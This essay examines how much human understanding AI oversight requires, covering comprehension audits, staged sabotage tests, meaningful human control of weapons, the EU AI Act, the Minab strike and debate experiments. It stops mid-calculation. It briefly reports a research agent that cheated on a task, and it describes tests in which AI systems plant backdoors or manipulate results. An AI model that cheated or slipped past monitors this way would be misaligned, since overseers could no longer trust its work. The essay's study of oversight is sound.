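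There is some evidence that people learn less about new code when AI helps them write it. Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* describes a randomized trial in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help took about as long as the others but scored 50% on a later comprehension quiz, compared with 67%. The gap was largest in debugging. The trial doesn't show that experts lose understanding they already have, which worries Lin and colleagues more.

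Supporters of this view also claim that oversight tends to fail suddenly once people's understanding falls below a threshold. This is plausible for emergencies, when a person either works out what went wrong in time or doesn't. But they have no measurements of this threshold for any job, and if oversight gets worse gradually, any required level of understanding will be partly arbitrary.

When someone falls below the threshold, Lin and colleagues would redesign how the person works with the AI, narrow the person's role, or give the responsibility to people who can handle it. They say the threshold doesn't constrain automation and isn't a proposal for regulation. The requirement to stop work comes from Bodkin and colleagues.

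### Choosing and examining the work

A comprehension audit is an oral examination on a piece of research or engineering. The auditors are experts, preferably from outside the lab, who work inside it for months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks that can withstand deception. The auditors would need at least the second level.

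They examine what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, a meaningful unit of work that a person or team is accountable for and that changes the organization's products or beliefs. Examples include an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may consist of hundreds of AI agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

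Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or new, and others at random. They also look for signs that people weren't paying attention, such as a fall in the number of review comments per line of code, which Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source AI projects. The auditors read the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice that might last up to 90 minutes.

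The meeting resembles a thesis defense. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, and the auditors follow up on their answers. Contributors may use AI to find and display files but not to analyze anything or produce answers. They must also say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work. Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect there must be someone on the team who does. The required depth varies:

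| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to the decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | Model internals and the root causes of model behavior |

If auditors had examined the Bun rewrite, they would have expected Sumner to understand deeply how the new code behaved, though not to know its million lines by heart. He already knew the program's design because he had created it. But if asked how many file names the new version could store, someone who knew only the original would have given a figure about 31 times too high.

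### Grades and consequences

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important parts, or gaps left by an expert's departure, and comes with a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap results in a failure.

After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution. The lab pauses every release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the auditors have verified that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a failed audit, because fear of punishment would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

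Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits. In one, a team has built a system that tries many ways of training a model and automatically passes the best version to other teams. An auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the team lead says the system excludes it. A colleague then opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every code change and all the tests were passing.

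In the other, an engineer saw a six-point swing in a benchmark score, reran the test and reported the second result. The engineer can list three possible causes but can't justify discarding the first run. The team passes the comprehension audit because the engineer understands the problem, despite handling it badly. Research can therefore pass the audit and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### How many audits are enough

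Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If auditors choose n contributions at random, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability d, they need

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ d,

which is the same as (1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − d. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f),

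rounded up to a whole number. If a quarter of contributions would fail and the lab wants a 99% chance of finding out, this is

ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) ≈ 16.01,

so it needs 17 audits. With a failure rate of 10% it needs 44, with 5% it needs 90, and with 1% it needs 459. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for warning signs as well when failures are rare.

The formula assumes that auditors select contributions at random and that one contribution's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose a lab has 20 equally productive teams, and five of them understand none of their work, so the failure rate is again 25%. If the auditors save time by taking all 17 contributions from four randomly chosen teams, they will miss all five failing teams about 28% of the time, rather than 1%. The formula also assumes that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If it does so only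 half the time, f is effectively 12.5%, and the lab needs 35 audits.

The audits can find one failure and still miss most of the others. In a lab with 1,000 contributions a quarter, 250 of which would fail, 17 audits would find about four. The other 246 would go ahead unless the lab looked further, which Bodkin and colleagues expect it to do after any failure. Their main concern is that a lab will gradually stop understanding its own research, and the audits are well suited to detecting that. The audits offer much less protection against a single dangerous flaw, which people who hold the ceiling view fear most.

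### Cost, rehearsal and auditors who use AI

No lab has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, with no obligation to stop work after a failure. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, not counting the auditors' initial training. That is a small amount of time for a large AI company, but it leaves out the time researchers would need to understand their work well enough to pass, which could be much greater. A lab that enforced the standard could use AI output only as fast as its staff could understand it, so a competitor without audits could move faster.

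Bodkin and colleagues accept that this pressure could lead labs to weaken the audits. They reply that labs have their own reasons to keep track of what they are building, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Neither promise covers testing what the staff understand. They think the best protection would be a law requiring audits of all competing labs, by auditors the labs can't choose. A national law would still leave foreign competitors free to go faster.

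People might also rehearse their answers. Auditors leave little time for this by preparing in secret and giving short notice, and they can go beyond their planned questions when an answer sounds memorized. Researchers could still study all their work in case of an audit, but that would be a good outcome. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully.

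Auditors who depend on AI themselves are a harder problem. They may use AI to learn about a contribution, but they must ask questions and assign grades based on their own understanding, and the review board watches for auditors who rely on AI too much. But if Claude wrote the code, and the researcher and the auditor both learned how it works from Claude's explanations, the researcher will give the answer the auditor expects even if those explanations leave out a flaw. In the fictional audit, someone found the flaw by opening the code, so auditors would have to check answers against the code itself, not a summary.

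The pilot wouldn't settle this. One goal is for two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time, but they could agree because the same AI misled both. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that if the audits found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at finding problems.

### What nuclear operators have to know

The United States already requires nuclear reactor operators to keep proving their competence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, a license covers one facility and lasts six years. Operators at power reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before they return. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires every licensed operator to pass a written exam every two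 years and an operating test every year. Training covers emergencies such as a loss of coolant, which operators can practice on a simulator.

The closest parallel to a failed audit is in a newer rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program*. A nuclear plant operator who fails or doesn't complete the exam held every two years must stop licensed duties until they have finished any necessary retraining and passed a retake. The plant can keep running with other staff, whereas a failed comprehension audit stops the work and leaves the people in place. Nuclear regulators can also test every operator on a plant that changes slowly. A lab may rewrite much of its code between exams, so its auditors have to sample recent work.

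The list of lectures for reactor operators starts with the theory and principles of operation. AI researchers have no comparable theory of why a model behaves as it does, and comprehension audits don't require them to explain its behavior. Bodkin and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to require more understanding than the industry generally has. The standard would presumably rise if researchers learned more.

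Misalignment may lie in the part that researchers don't have to explain. In the vault example, a team could pass an audit by explaining its data, training code and test results perfectly, without knowing whether its reporter tells the truth or tells people what they would believe anyway. The audits would still cover many other dangers. For example, one of Anthropic's research agents cheated by having the strong model pick the most common answer and ignore the weak model. A person who had to explain that method to an auditor would probably have noticed the cheating.

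Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a safety brake, but say these don't make automated research safe. They want labs to combine the audits with other safeguards, such as controls on what AI systems can do. They also think human oversight should remain compulsory until someone makes a strong safety case for doing without it.

### Testing oversight directly

People can understand a piece of work and still miss sabotage in it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether oversight catches problems. It discusses the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

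One of their measures is a staged attack. In a sealed-off copy of the lab's working environment, testers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, hide backdoors in code or manipulate test results. They record what share of attempts the lab's oversight catches. The test doesn't measure whether the system would attempt sabotage without instructions, and the system may behave differently in an artificial environment.

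Another method is to look back at real work. The lab takes a random sample of AI-generated code changes, analyses and logs, and records who reviewed each one and how closely. It then tracks which turn out to have defects, how serious the defects are and how long they took to find. If defects become more common under the same level of review, the work needs more oversight than before. But the lab can count only the defects that someone eventually finds, and researchers may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper.

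Bodkin and colleagues object that the staged attacks, as described, test automated monitoring more than human understanding, and that the retrospectives reveal problems only after they happen. They add that neither measure has a defined level at which work must stop. Chan and colleagues leave whether and how to require human oversight to later research.

A staged attack is a better test than an audit of whether reviewers are rubber-stamping work, because the testers know which work is unsound and can see whether reviewers reject it. Labs could also use staged attacks to test the audits. If teams that passed their audits caught no more planted sabotage than teams that failed, there would be little reason to stop work over a failed audit.

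## How much understanding meaningful human control requires

The question of how much people must understand predates comprehension audits. Campaigners, philosophers and lawyers have debated it since 2013, mostly with regard to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Their standard, meaningful human control, requires more than a human's formal presence in a decision, but they disagree about how much more.

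### Where the standard came from

The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British weapons-law organization Article 36, argued that this promise excluded very little, because someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, even if the weapon then chooses its own targets. A 2011 note on British military doctrine had said that letting a drone fire without human approval would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal as long as the drone's control system properly applied the laws of war.

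Article 36 thought this misunderstood the law. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can specify in advance how much harm is excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgment about each attack. This is similar to the difficulty of stating in Lean that a plan is safe, except that Article 36 didn't expect a better definition to solve the problem.

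Article 36 therefore set out three requirements:

1. The operator and the people who plan the attack have enough information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there.
2. A person takes a positive action to start the attack.
3. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

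These apply to each individual attack. One attack may have several targets, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need someone to consider the target and its surroundings at the time. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that meaningful control requires more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

This rules out the emptiest kind of sign-off, but an operator might still receive a complete file on a target and have only thirty seconds to read it, or have all day and lack the training to see what is wrong with it.

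### Tracking: whether the system responds to the right reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory. They started from Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and its users as one decision-making process, and turn the two tests into conditions called tracking and tracing.

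A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons in a situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and a tennis example illustrates it. A viewer sees Federer close to beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final, leaves to make coffee, and returns to see Federer serving for the match. The viewer turns off the television, sure that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. The match later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief was true and reasonable, but it did not track the result, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

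For a weapon, let P be the fact that children are present at the target, and B the operator's belief, formed by using the system, that they are. Tracking requires that

if P were true, B would be true, and

if P were false, B would be false.

This has to hold across a wide range of situations, including ones that haven't come up. The system doesn't have to be infallible, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be. The system also has to respond when people's reasons change, for example by calling off an attack once the commander has reason to.

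A good record doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies very well. It was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A photograph of a husky in the snow would expose this mistake. The vault example is harder because people can't label the cases that would expose the dishonest reporter.

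Tracking by itself doesn't require the operator to understand anything. The relevant reasons may belong to a designer or a legislator, as when a self-driving car obeys traffic law whatever its passenger thinks of the law. Changing the surroundings can also help, since a car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road without them. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio work toward more specific design requirements for partly automated cars.

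The reasons don't have to be good ones either. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty.

### Tracing: whether someone understands and is responsible

Only the tracing condition requires understanding. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

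That understanding can come before the decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Pilots can't assess the system's advice in that time, so their duty is to find out beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do. If the designers made this impossible to find out, the responsibility moves back to the designers.

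For a weapon, the two conditions imply roughly the following duties:

| Role | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Check that the system lets them act on the reasons that matter in the situation | Know what the system can do and accept responsibility for using it |
| Commander | Use the system only where it can respond to the facts that matter | Know its accuracy, its legal limits, its exposure to hacking, whether staff can switch it off at once, and how well they are trained |
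| Designer | Build the system so that it responds to those facts, or restrict where it operates | Make its limits easy for users to check, and accept a share of the responsibility |

Tracing requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept moral responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders will handle the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Even if everyone means well, nobody satisfies the condition, because each group has only half of what it requires.

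Scholars disagree about how close to the decision the understanding has to be. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda has argued that no operator is needed at that point if commanders properly follow a targeting procedure such as NATO's when they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that present procedures are enough. A commander may be unable to assess a weapon's software even when a procedure requires it.

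Sumner's approval of the Bun rewrite would arguably satisfy tracing, since he knew the program, had seen how Claude went wrong and decided to merge it. It wouldn't satisfy a rule that someone must consider each change individually. The use of a much more capable AI system could fail both tests. If its developers can't tell what it would do when unobserved, they may not understand the effects of using it well enough for tracing, no matter how many of its outputs they read.

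### Four levels of requirement

The requirements people have proposed can be put in order of how much they demand:

| Requirement | What the person can do | Errors this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Halt the system or refuse its output | Failures that are already obvious |
| Knowledge of limits | Recognize conditions in which the system is unreliable | Use in the wrong conditions |
| Interpretation | Tell what an output means and what it rests on | Misread outputs and unsuitable evidence |
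| Independent judgment | Form a separate view of whether this output is right | Errors in outputs that look normal |

The power to stop requires authority, and the other three are useless without that power. An analyst who can see that a target is wrong isn't in control if nobody listens.

Suppose a system labels 100 objects in aerial photographs, half of them seen through cloud. It labels 45 of the 50 clear ones and 15 of the 50 cloudy ones correctly, or 60% overall. A person who has a stop button but doesn't know when to use it is a rubber stamp. If they know that the system does badly in cloud, they can reject all 50 cloudy labels without judging any photograph themselves, and 90% of the remaining labels will be right. This also discards 15 correct labels and leaves five wrong ones. Someone who can interpret the output may catch a few of those five, for example by noticing that a label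 rests on a photograph taken years ago. If the photograph is clear and recent, finding the error takes someone who can look at it and disagree with the label.

So a person's sign-off can add information even if they can't judge individual outputs, provided they can tell when the system's limits apply and the AI's recommendation doesn't already account for those limits. If the system lowered its own confidence in cloudy conditions, for example, the person would have much less to add.

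The ceiling view is essentially that only independent judgment catches the most dangerous failures, and that people will lose the ability to exercise it as AI systems improve. Supporters of delegation rely more on knowledge of a system's limits, which they hope to learn from its record and from tests. This knowledge helps most when failures follow a pattern someone has already noticed, and is little use against a system that behaves differently only in situations nobody has tested.

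### What the legal texts require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance;
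2. remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
5. intervene or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article makes the organization that uses the system choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 therefore explicitly covers the power to stop, knowledge of limits and interpretation. It is less clear about independent judgment. People must be able to reverse an output, but the list doesn't require that they can tell whether a normal-looking output is wrong. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for some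 police, border and asylum work.

The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026. McClune (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that a delay has given most global companies until December 2027. She complains that nobody has specified how to comply, how to enforce the rules or who the overseer should be. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out most of the decisions that alignment researchers worry about, such as whether to accept an AI system's safety research.

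The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the texts on weapons are much vaguer. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Britain's policy, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, is that a weapon shouldn't identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Draft text from the 2025 UN talks called for context-appropriate human judgment and control. None of these phrases specifies how much the human must understand. Campaigners welcomed the British statement as recognition that there is a limit, but said it lacked detail.

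The word "appropriate" is vague because defending a ship against missiles and attacking a building in a city call for very different kinds of judgment, and a single rule might be too strict for one and too weak for the other. But the vagueness also lets a government decide for itself how little understanding is enough.

### Oversight that people can't carry out

A legal requirement can also be precise and still be impossible for people to meet. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He concluded, partly from experiments on automation bias, that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies then do harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Green would require agencies to justify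 using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that after an accident in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. If an institution enforces Article 36's third requirement without the first, operators could similarly be held responsible for attacks they never had the information to assess.

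Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that searching for a sufficiently skilled individual is a mistake. The AI Act treats oversight mainly as a relationship between an AI system and a designated person. Banks argues that this person's ability to oversee the system depends on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people its decisions affect. A risk score that looks precise may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments on average 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. A professional who works mostly with such a system may get less of the disagreement that people learn from.

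Her account fits large projects well, because no one person understands all of a modern AI system or a military campaign. It is harder to turn into a rule. An examiner can test what an operator knows about a system's limits, but it is less obvious how to test whether colleagues disagree often enough. Her account is also hard to reconcile with tracing, which needs at least one person to have both the understanding and the responsibility.

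Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already answered part of Elish's criticism. They say tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand, so it is much more than a way to find someone to blame. Blaming an operator who lacked the relevant knowledge may be unfair and hard to defend in court. On their account, a moral crumple zone is evidence that the system was never under meaningful human control.

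They also accept much of what Green says about human limits. They want designers to use psychological and social research to find out whether people can actually do what a system requires of them, and to provide training and licensing where they can't. If the research shows that no one can do the job, the system fails the standard. This brings them close to Green in practice, but the law can still go wrong in the way he describes. An organization can appoint a trained overseer with a stop button and never measure whether that person catches errors.

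McClune gives an example of how human judgment can disappear from such a job. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The 2026 US war on Iran shows that a person can make the decision to strike while AI does much of the work behind it. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, analyzes data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the military relied on Maven to find priority targets and help choose weapons. The process still includes a person, who can select what will carry out a strike, order it and then watch the effects, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart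 System, and What Does It Do?* With Maven's help, the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

On that first day, February 28, a strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab, according to O'Connor. Other counts are somewhat higher. The US military opened an investigation in March but had not released its findings by November 26. The military still hadn't officially acknowledged responsibility when US Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

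Most of what people know about the cause of the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) adds old intelligence and old satellite images to the list. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Los Angeles Times found failures in the databases behind the targeting. The military missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's account of that investigation, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

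No one has confirmed AI's role in the strike, according to an NPR introduction reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. The introduction describes Anthropic's Claude as running inside Maven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used…*. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision.

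If they are right, someone had the power to stop the strike. That would meet Article 36's requirement of a positive human action, but it would not show what the person knew.

Some of Maven's limits were public. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and they measure only object identification. If the press reports are correct, the trouble at Minab was out-of-date information about what the site was, and an operator who knew only that Maven struggles in bad weather would have had no reason to worry. The operator needed either to know how old the evidence was, in order to interpret it, or to check the site independently.

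A belief based on old images fails to track the truth in the same way as one based on a repeat of last year's final. The images would have looked the same whether or not the site had since become a school, so the belief couldn't reflect the change. More confidence in the system's ability to read images would have made the problem worse.

An analyst with a recent photograph, a map and enough time could probably have recognized a school, so the gap was in information, not human ability. Time may have been the main shortage. Reviewing 1,000 targets separately for an hour each would take 125 people eight hours. Planners could have done much of this before the war, so the pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that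 this makes meaningful human control increasingly difficult.

AI could help narrow such a gap. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks help most when they use different evidence from the system being checked. If a second system consults the same outdated database, it will repeat the first one's mistake, and the operator will see two sources that agree.

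Unaided human judgment is not a safe alternative either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it copies the way militaries already work. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

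That check needs records. In March 2026, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). Without such records, commanders can't learn how often Maven misleads its users, so they can't know its limits as well as tracing requires. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the US military's first experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that AI targeting reduced civilian harm.

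The knowledge is also divided among several organizations. Palantir supplies the platform, other companies supply models that run inside it, the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the target databases, and officers choose the strikes. Each may understand its own part and assume that someone else has checked whether the information is current. This is how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's gap arises, with no single person who both understands the system's limits and feels responsible for what it does. The published evidence doesn't establish that this happened at Minab, which would require a detailed account of who knew what.

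*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, accept an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. In March 2026, shortly after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a formal program of record, which gave the system long-term status.

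## Whether AI debates make non-expert people more accurate

The hardest thing meaningful human control might require of people is judging each output independently, and debate is supposed to make this possible for non-experts. Several experiments have tested this with human judges, who choose between two answers when the researchers know which is right. Guessing would be right half the time, so debate is useful only if judges do clearly better than that. To justify using a second AI system, debate also has to produce better judgments than consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one.

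### Debates about a hidden story

Two early experiments found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right answer or a wrong answer to questions about them. The writers attached up to three excerpts from the story to each argument. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer each question. They could always skim the story, and in some rounds they also saw the excerpts, either alone or with both arguments. They were least accurate with only the story and most accurate with the excerpts but no arguments, so adding the arguments didn't help.

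Each writer had worked alone, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment that added a round of counter-arguments. People still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate under more favorable conditions. The researchers recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's competitive debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which software marked as genuine. In debates, these passages averaged 3.5% of the story. The judge could also ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.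 If the two procedures were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that people who had read the whole story would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending a false answer. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence, and in a third the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing sides. More skillful debaters and more patient judges could avoid many of these mistakes.

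The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted the story much less than the human debaters did, and it often repeated quotes. The comparison between the human debates and consultancies is also weaker because the researchers added consultancy partway through and the group of participants changed over time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the AI debaters stronger by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using the one that a model rated most persuasive. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Across the 953 judgments in the final phase, people's accuracy was 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. They were more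 accurate with debate than with consultancy both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates. Debate closed most of the gap between people with no help and people with access to the whole text, who had scored 89% on similar questions in earlier research.

These judges could rely on the quotes, as the judges of the human debates could. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater arguing for the false answer could invent a different story in which that answer was true, and the judge could not tell. They also note that training had made their models inclined to be honest, so the result might not hold for deceptive models.

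### Judges who already have an opinion

People have strong views about many things that matter, though not about the plot of an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of them. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, first alone and then again after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources.

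A person's general outlook didn't settle these claims. One of them said that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols, which is true but might sound wrong to someone who strongly believes in masks. The two groups therefore started out about equally accurate:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
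| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical judges, though the latter could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The paper's abstract presents these two gaps as gains in accuracy, but debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The rest of the gap for mainstream judges arose because consultancy made them less accurate. The same 68 people produced all 448 sessions of each kind, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from independent sessions.

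Consultancy did harm because GPT-4o could persuade judges to abandon correct answers. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% of all judges and 39.5% of mainstream judges still had it at the end. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

### Unfamiliar science and a low starting point

The judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were less likely to have strong opinions because they knew little about the subjects. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments on ten areas of science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

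Before the debate, the researchers asked each person about the topic in general and then about a narrower point. They wrote the false statements to seem plausible to people with a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative, that the government paid for research and then gave up on the idea, fits that belief much better. The researchers also kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal.

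This is why accuracy started so low. Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 47 held the true general belief, and 29 of them chose the right specific answer before the debate, compared with only 9 of the 45 who held the false belief. Overall, 38 out of 92 (41.3%) were right, which is worse than guessing. After the debate, 53 (57.6%) were right.

If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, which is more than half of the actual gain. People who guess would give up right answers as often as wrong ones, but 35% of those who were wrong at first switched to the right answer (19 of 54), and only 11% of those who were right switched away from it (4 of 38). The improvement remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.028).

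Whether 57.6% is better than chance is a separate question. If a share s of n people are right, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) = 0.576 ± 0.101,

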